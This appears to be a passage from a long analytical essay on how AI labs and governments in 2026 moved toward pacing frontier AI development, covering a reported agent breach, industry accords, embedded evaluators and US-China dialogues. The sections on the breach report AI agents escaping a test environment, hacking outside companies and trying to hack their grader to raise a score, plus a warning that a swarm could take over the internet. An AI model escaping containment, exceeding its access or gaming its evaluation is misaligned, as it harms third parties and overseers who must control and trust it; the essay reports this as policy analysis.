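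John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later worked briefly at Anthropic, wrote that he signed the statement because it would help establish common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. A researcher who privately thinks the labs are moving too fast cannot be sure that researchers at other labs agree. Two friends can ask each other, but a public list of names lets a thousand people, most of whom have never met, see at once that they agree. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

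### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its model training because of it.

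In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI had therefore already held back twice, at least briefly, before any rival had promised to do the same. The July signatories described real pressure, but it did not stop one company from pausing after a frightening accident.

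Amodei later treated the breach as a warning to the whole industry, since similar but less serious incidents had happened at other labs, including his own. He was worried because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet.

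### Nine hours in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed that many researchers at both companies thought AI could wipe out humanity. He put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

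Members of Congress began demanding action. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work, possibly together with other labs, though he was unsure all of them would agree. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an interview he gave *Fortune* that Friday. When the editor asked why he did not get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and work out a plan, Altman said, "I think that will happen." He would not describe "private discussions" that he thought the group should announce together, and he added that nobody should let egos or profit get in the way.

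Amodei's essay appeared at 10 the next morning, New York time. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face breach. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he believed an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

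*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies. The table also lists what each man promised and his relationship with Amodei, and includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta for comparison.

| Leader | Relations with Amodei | Response to the call | What he promised in his response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Funded OpenAI when Amodei worked there, and now sells Anthropic computing capacity | "Dario is right," after one hour | Nothing specific |
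| Altman | Former colleague, openly hostile | Agreed after two and a half hours | To admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic would |
| Hassabis | Cordial competitor, and Google owns part of Anthropic | Called the direction correct after nine hours | Nothing specific, since "the details need working through" |
| Zuckerberg | Never worked with him | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | Nothing |

Amodei made one firm commitment, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic that employees have, and left limits on the rate of progress for later. Altman made the same commitment on evaluators that day. He later said progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because preparing evidence of safety and monitoring models takes time and money.

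International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had privately discussed a new body to set common safety standards. The body might set checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models became more powerful. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had already written that the company would work with other labs on safety with or without government support.

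OpenAI and Anthropic were holding talks while their chief executives were estranged. Staff could hold them because they concerned standards, which can be written down and argued over clause by clause. Within a week, a subscriber lawsuit accused the companies of an illegal pact, giving everyone involved a reason to say less.

### Zuckerberg's objection and the White House accord

Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and some other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump did not want to lose the American lead over China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, who hoped the moment might change what the industry counts as success. He pointed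 out that airlines get credit for arriving on time and not crashing.

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, the companies gathered in one room at the president's invitation, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and uses it for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed in person, as did Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google, so two of the four men who had spoken up on 12 September did not sign.

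The companies promised internal safety controls, outside auditors to check whether they worked, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

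This helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign. The four leaders of 12 September had endorsed a slower pace, which he had refused to do. The accord covered more companies because its commitments were weaker, and no company would have to develop AI more slowly under it. Critics thought self-policing was the wrong approach altogether. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, was more favourable and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

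The accord originally had no dates. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, it agreed on some dates with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| By the end of | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
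| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a timetable for introducing technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

These dates make it easier to see who is keeping the accord, but they remain voluntary, and none is a deadline for an auditor to finish its work. The government and the companies have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). One of the task force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who had doubted the labs' motives in September, so a company that ignores the deadlines will have to explain itself to an official who can investigate it for other reasons.

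### Outsiders with office badges

The evaluators were the most concrete result of 12 September. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable.

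On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI described its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication.

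METR therefore has people inside both companies, which could make coordination much easier. In the assurance game described earlier, Amodei would slow down only if he thought OpenAI would probably do so too, and his memories of Altman make that hard to believe. If METR's staff could publicly confirm that OpenAI had delayed a training run, Amodei would not have to rely on Altman's word. Neither company would have to show the other its plans, which would also reduce the risk that news of a close race makes both of them hurry.

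Verification is only a possibility so far. The evaluators can check a promise about pace only if a company makes one, and in September neither company had set a figure. The evaluators also work with the consent of the companies they evaluate.

### Two weeks and six weeks

In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because a pause would delay the benefits. He proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

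Anthropic immediately adopted a weak version of the speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The law Amodei has in mind would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

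The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because the lab can keep using its older models in the meantime. If a new model makes research *g* times as fast, waiting *w* days to use it delays every later milestone by *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days. A 14-day wait therefore causes a delay of seven days when the new model doubles the speed of research, and about three days when it increases the speed by 30%. A 90-day wait would cause a delay of 45 days in the first case and 21 in the second.

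The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought the offer pitifully small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but after reading the second essay he changed the figure to 85. Häggström himself thinks the driver should stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits add up to 84 days, but by the calculation above they would gain only 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research.

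Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, so it is fairer to judge him by the six-week delay and the law he proposed. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it is far less than the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Gaining one year would take almost nine such delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that assumption is wrong, a modest delay would not be enough.

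### Did any lab measurably slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back particular models. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case because its length and date are known. OpenAI paused training in July, slowed Astra in August and, on 28 September, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

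Two of OpenAI's three actions came before Amodei's essay, so his call for a slowdown can't have caused them. Nor did they keep Astra back for long. By 17 November the research group Epoch AI had published tests of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

It is much harder to say whether the frontier as a whole moved more slowly than it would have otherwise. A company can delay a model because it fears an accident, is short of chips or finds the model disappointing, and outsiders can't tell which. AI was also speeding up its own development during these months, so progress could have been slower than the labs were capable of and still faster than in the spring. To measure restraint, an evaluator would need to see the plans a lab had before it decided to slow down and compare them with what it did. METR's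 staff might be able to do this at Anthropic, but nobody can do it from release dates.

The two companies also measure pace differently. Anthropic's speed limit is a fixed number of days, counted from when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Altman has described pacing in terms of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to train further or release. Under that approach, OpenAI waits until its staff can make the case confidently, which might take a day or a year. Lehane has asked for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, so OpenAI evidently thinks the industry still needs them.

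Each measure has a weakness. An outsider can easily check whether 14 days have passed, but the wait is the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one. A safety case depends on the danger, but the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the case is good enough. As long as one company uses a fixed wait and the other uses safety cases, each can sincerely believe that it is slowing down and its rival is not. To coordinate, they would have to agree on a common measure and the level at which it requires them to stop. So far, they have come closer to showing restraint separately and talking about it in public.

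### A common fright, or an election?

The Hugging Face breach probably explains much of Altman's change of heart, since he had been a leading advocate of faster development before July. It seems to explain less of the wider change. Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, and the three regulation plans also came before OpenAI disclosed the breach. By 12 September the breach was more than seven weeks old. Zuckerberg had also heard about it and drew a different conclusion.

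Political pressure explains the date better. Coxon had resigned four days before, the midterm elections were less than eight weeks away, and legislators were pleading with the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The accord also fits this explanation, because the companies signed up for voluntary audits once the president offered them, and none had to accept a limit on speed.

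That same Saturday night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the call was either "an election-season psyop" or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. This was a good test because it depended on what the companies did. Anthropic has partly passed it. It admitted evaluators without a law requiring it, and Amodei announced the six-week delay 27 days after the election. OpenAI admitted evaluators too and halted a rollout, but it has given no comparable figure for how much it slowed.

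Politics still mattered after election day. Amodei's second essay proposed legislation, and a company that already follows a mild version of a rule is well placed to argue against a strict one.

### Who stood to gain?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic. Leading companies do have an interest in preserving their lead. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing on 19 November, ten weeks after the first essay. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before.

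The rise in the share price weakens the delay as evidence of good faith, because an insincere company could also make a promise that costs it little. Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would cost Anthropic much, or they thought good relations with regulators were worth more. But share prices move for many reasons in a single morning, and a precaution that costs little may still be sincere.

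OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain by profit. Altman said on 11 September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This let Anthropic list first, which executives at both companies had been competing to do. The simplest reading is that OpenAI gave up something it wanted, though it might have had other reasons to wait and cited safety because it sounded better.

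Musk's interests conflicted the most. He had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, so his endorsement surprised people. Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, which gives him a reason to be polite to Amodei, but a slowdown might reduce how much computing Anthropic needs. Their commercial tie could therefore explain the friendly tone of his message better than his support for a slowdown.

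### Did ties among staff bring the leaders together?

Employees had a common position in July, two months before their bosses did. They knew each other well, since many had moved between the labs. Coxon could accuse two companies because he had worked at both. Amodei says recruits also connect rival labs. When one tells him he chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks him to tell the companies he turned down. After a few such messages, Amodei says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this, since a researcher who cares about safety and has offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI will ask why only one of them lets outsiders in.

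Meta is the best evidence that ties among staff were not enough to win a chief executive's support. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk both signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown. Musk endorsed the slowdown even though none of the 20 most prominent signatories worked for him. Pressure from staff may have influenced Altman and Hassabis, whose senior scientists signed, but a chief executive who controls his company, as Zuckerberg does, can ignore it.

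### Was friendship needed?

Nothing suggests that the leaders had made up. Musk was still suing OpenAI over the iPhone, and Altman's appeal to put egos aside suggests that the leaders were not on friendly terms. Altman and Amodei had the worst relationship, yet they were the two who made matching commitments that day. Hassabis, who got on best with Amodei, replied last and most cautiously.

The leaders therefore did not need to be friends to agree publicly, in principle, on a slowdown. Their shared past may still have mattered. All four men who endorsed the slowdown belonged to the small circle that had argued about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2010s, and Zuckerberg, the one who objected, did not. Membership in that circle predicts the leaders' responses in September better than how much they liked one another.

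With only five people, this could easily be a coincidence. The selection problem also applies here. Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis came to know each other partly because they already thought AI could be dangerous, and that belief alone might explain why they wanted to slow down in 2026. Zuckerberg was always more optimistic, so he might have objected even if he had spent a year in the house on Delano Avenue. Still, years of argument had given the other four a common vocabulary. Amodei did not need to explain to Musk, Altman or Hassabis what recursive self-improvement was or why it might be dangerous, and they could respond to his essay within hours.

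The estrangement between Amodei and Altman may have affected the kind of agreement they looked for. Friends might have been content with a promise to hold back, as Judge Gary's guests were. Amodei proposed evaluators with laptops and badges, and asked for a law, at least partly because he wanted commitments that others could verify. If his distrust of Altman contributed to that, the feud did some good. It may also have done harm. Altman spoke of four leaders working out a plan in one room, but three months later Anthropic and OpenAI still had not agreed on a figure for how much to slow down. Leaders on better terms might have agreed on one privately before the first essay appeared, although doing so could have been legally risky.

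## Do personal ties connect American and Chinese AI developers?

Nobody who endorsed the slowdown on 12 September runs a Chinese company, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises the part of Amodei's essay where he argues that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, he argues, the Chinese projects could pull ahead and run the risks that American labs are trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China would then be able to dominate democracies militarily. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, which could lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety work.

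### How much can American labs slow down?

Suppose American labs are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese labs continue at the old American speed. The lead lasts a year, by which time American labs are six months behind where they would have been. That six-month delay uses up their whole lead, and it is much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. But if Chinese labs can manage only half the old American speed, American labs could run at half speed indefinitely and stay ahead.

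Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is closer to the optimistic view. The American research lead is only a few months, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, so the American lab could slow to just over half speed and still keep up. Parrack warns that China could erase the lead overnight by stealing or copying American models, and proposes using some of the time gained to secure the labs.

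*America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with President Trump against slowing down.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines what counts as a lead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI in its factories and hospitals. A very large lead could also be dangerous because of Fearon's commitment problem, with China as the declining power. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

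Chinese officials treated the essay as American policy. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. A reader similarly wrote in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a grave danger. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer suggests that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

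### Colleagues on both sides of the Pacific

In 2014 and 2015, Amodei was a researcher at the Silicon Valley lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company. His name comes first among more than 30 on a 2015 paper about software that could transcribe both English and Mandarin.

Many less famous researchers have similar ties. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other two countries, though the number had almost stopped growing by 2021.

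Only some heads of Chinese AI labs studied in the United States. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under a former student of Geoffrey Hinton. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, studied in Hangzhou and made his career in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

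People can work together without understanding each other's politics. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese man Zhang met at a conference in Seoul who read the research papers, travelled widely and worked closely with researchers. When Zhang explained Amodei's belief that democracies must dominate AI because it could bring enormous power, the man was baffled and found it almost too simple to be true.

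In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote in a widely read blog post that he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. He thought Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu also wrote that he could not slack off, because other companies would develop their models anyway. American lab employees had described the same pressure in July, but Liu concluded that he should help DeepSeek compete. Readers' comments were overwhelmingly supportive. Zhang thinks the Chinese people in closest contact with American AI researchers are starting to believe that the Americans are motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. Online comments are a poor sample of opinion, but these suggest that contact alone has not produced trust.

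### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists have tried to build trust more deliberately through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II dialogue that began in 2023. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes it as a response to AI in the tradition of Pugwash. IDAIS lists four meetings up to July 2025, each ending with a public statement.

| Meeting | Date | What the signatories called for |
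|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Global action on safety, including registration of the most capable models |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines, such as no AI copying or improving itself without human approval |
| Venice | September 2024 | Cooperation on AI safety as a "global public good", with plans for emergencies |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, and red lines that countries can verify |

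The best-known participants are academics. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004, signed the first three statements, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to IDAIS. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among the known signatories, and neither are Altman, Amodei, Hassabis or Musk. Liang reportedly declined an invitation to an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

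Other scientific meetings draw on the same circle. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the 14 members of the steering committee for a conference on AI safety research held in Singapore in May 2026. Five came from Chinese institutions, including Yao and two colleagues from Tsinghua. Zhou Bowen of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab was the closest to a developer, since the lab trains its own models. The American labs had an indirect link through Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. China also nominated a member of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

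So the dialogues connect Chinese academics with Western ones better than they connect the people who decide when to train a model. Pugwash had the same weakness but partly overcame it because Soviet scientists such as Millionshchikov and Velikhov had access to their leaders. Yao has some standing with China's leader, Xi Jinping, who wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his twenty years of teaching in China. But the letter was about education and scientific research and does not show that Xi takes Yao's advice on AI safety.

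### Talks between the governments

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no formal talks on it in 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Geneva meeting stalled. They recommend that both governments send senior officials and technical experts, keep export controls off the agenda, and exchange safety practices rather than negotiate anything like an arms treaty.

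Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 August, officials from several Chinese agencies and private experts from both countries met in Beijing for a "Track 1.5" dialogue, a format that brings together officials and private experts. The agenda included AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

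On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel at a summit in Washington. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), CBS News described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

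Their governments also set up a regular dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to share their practices for testing advanced models before release.

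Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global AI rules. None of these agreements limits how fast either country's companies develop AI.

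Presidents Trump and Xi seem to get on well. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and briefly hugging. But any influence Trump's affection for Xi may have on American policy did not stop the US Commerce Department from further restricting China's access to advanced chips three days earlier, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

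### Chips, passports and copied models

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. A developer distills a stronger model by sending it large numbers of questions and training its own model to reproduce the answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

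Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. The disagreement matters for pacing because if Chinese labs advance largely by copying, they will have less to copy when American labs slow down, and Amodei's limit is looser than it looks. The limit holds if Chinese labs would advance nearly as fast on their own.

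Anthropic had already made this part of its case for controls in May, when its policy paper *2028* (2026) argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. The Decoder reports that the paper attributes Chinese labs' progress partly to smuggled chips and rented access to American ones, and cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026.

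Fear of copying also rules out some ways of building trust. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other a kind of access in 2025 that an American lab is unlikely to give a company the US government accuses of copying. Anthropic's rules forbid such access. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company had barred customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in autumn 2025, said he left partly because of the company's hostile statements about China.

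Both governments have also made travel harder. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they would reveal secrets or be detained there. In May 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, but students choosing where to do a doctorate before then could not have known that he would soften the threat.

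Contact can damage a person's reputation too. When Senator Bernie Sanders shared a stage with two Chinese academics to discuss the dangers of AI, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* treated the event as evidence of common cause with the Chinese leadership.

### Signs of worry in Beijing

In November 2026 an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 3 November China's economic planning agency had said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety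 standards for the whole life of an AI system.

The *Qiushi* essay comes close to what Amodei had written two months earlier and what the IDAIS signatories had written in 2024. Chinese scientists who attended the dialogues may have helped make such language acceptable, but no public record traces the essay to them. The essay points to how models were already behaving, which suggests another source. Chinese officials could read public accounts of the Hugging Face breach without knowing any Americans. The essay also suits Beijing diplomatically, because it makes China look responsible while Trump rejects global rules. As an article in a party journal, it does not commit DeepSeek to anything.

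### Did an idea get from a meeting into a decision?

The most promising case is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua had been running a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, so experts on both sides had discussed such dangers well before their presidents did. But the United States had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022, and American officials could have proposed it without scholars' help. The dialogue may have made China more willing to accept it, though no Chinese official is on record saying so.

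Ideas have also reached Chinese institutions. In February 2025 a group that included several IDAIS participants launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the government institutes that Britain and the United States had created to test AI models. Its founders' international contacts probably helped, since its main role at first was to represent China abroad. But even without those contacts, they could have copied Britain's institute, which was a public example. The association also had no power to stop a Chinese lab from releasing a model.

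In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose head sat on the Singapore committee, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable dangers, a term IDAIS had used in Beijing 16 months earlier. This is the best evidence that an idea moved from the scientists' circle to a developer, because some of the same people were involved in both. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks with danger thresholds by May 2024, so the lab may have borrowed from those.

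For the leading Chinese companies, official summits seem to matter more than friendships. At a summit the British and South Korean governments organised in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed safety commitments alongside the main American labs. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made broadly similar promises through a Chinese industry association. There is no public evidence that a conversation at IDAIS changed what DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot trained or released, or any American lab's plans.

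The incident channel resembles the emergency planning that scientists called for in Venice two years earlier, but the nuclear hotline of 1963 is an older and more obvious model, and the summer's escapes gave both governments a new reason to want a hotline. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Because the channel runs between governments, a lab that lost control of a model would presumably have to tell its own government before anyone could warn the other side. An engineer with a former classmate at DeepSeek could pass on the warning sooner, but she might then have to explain the call to her employer and the FBI.
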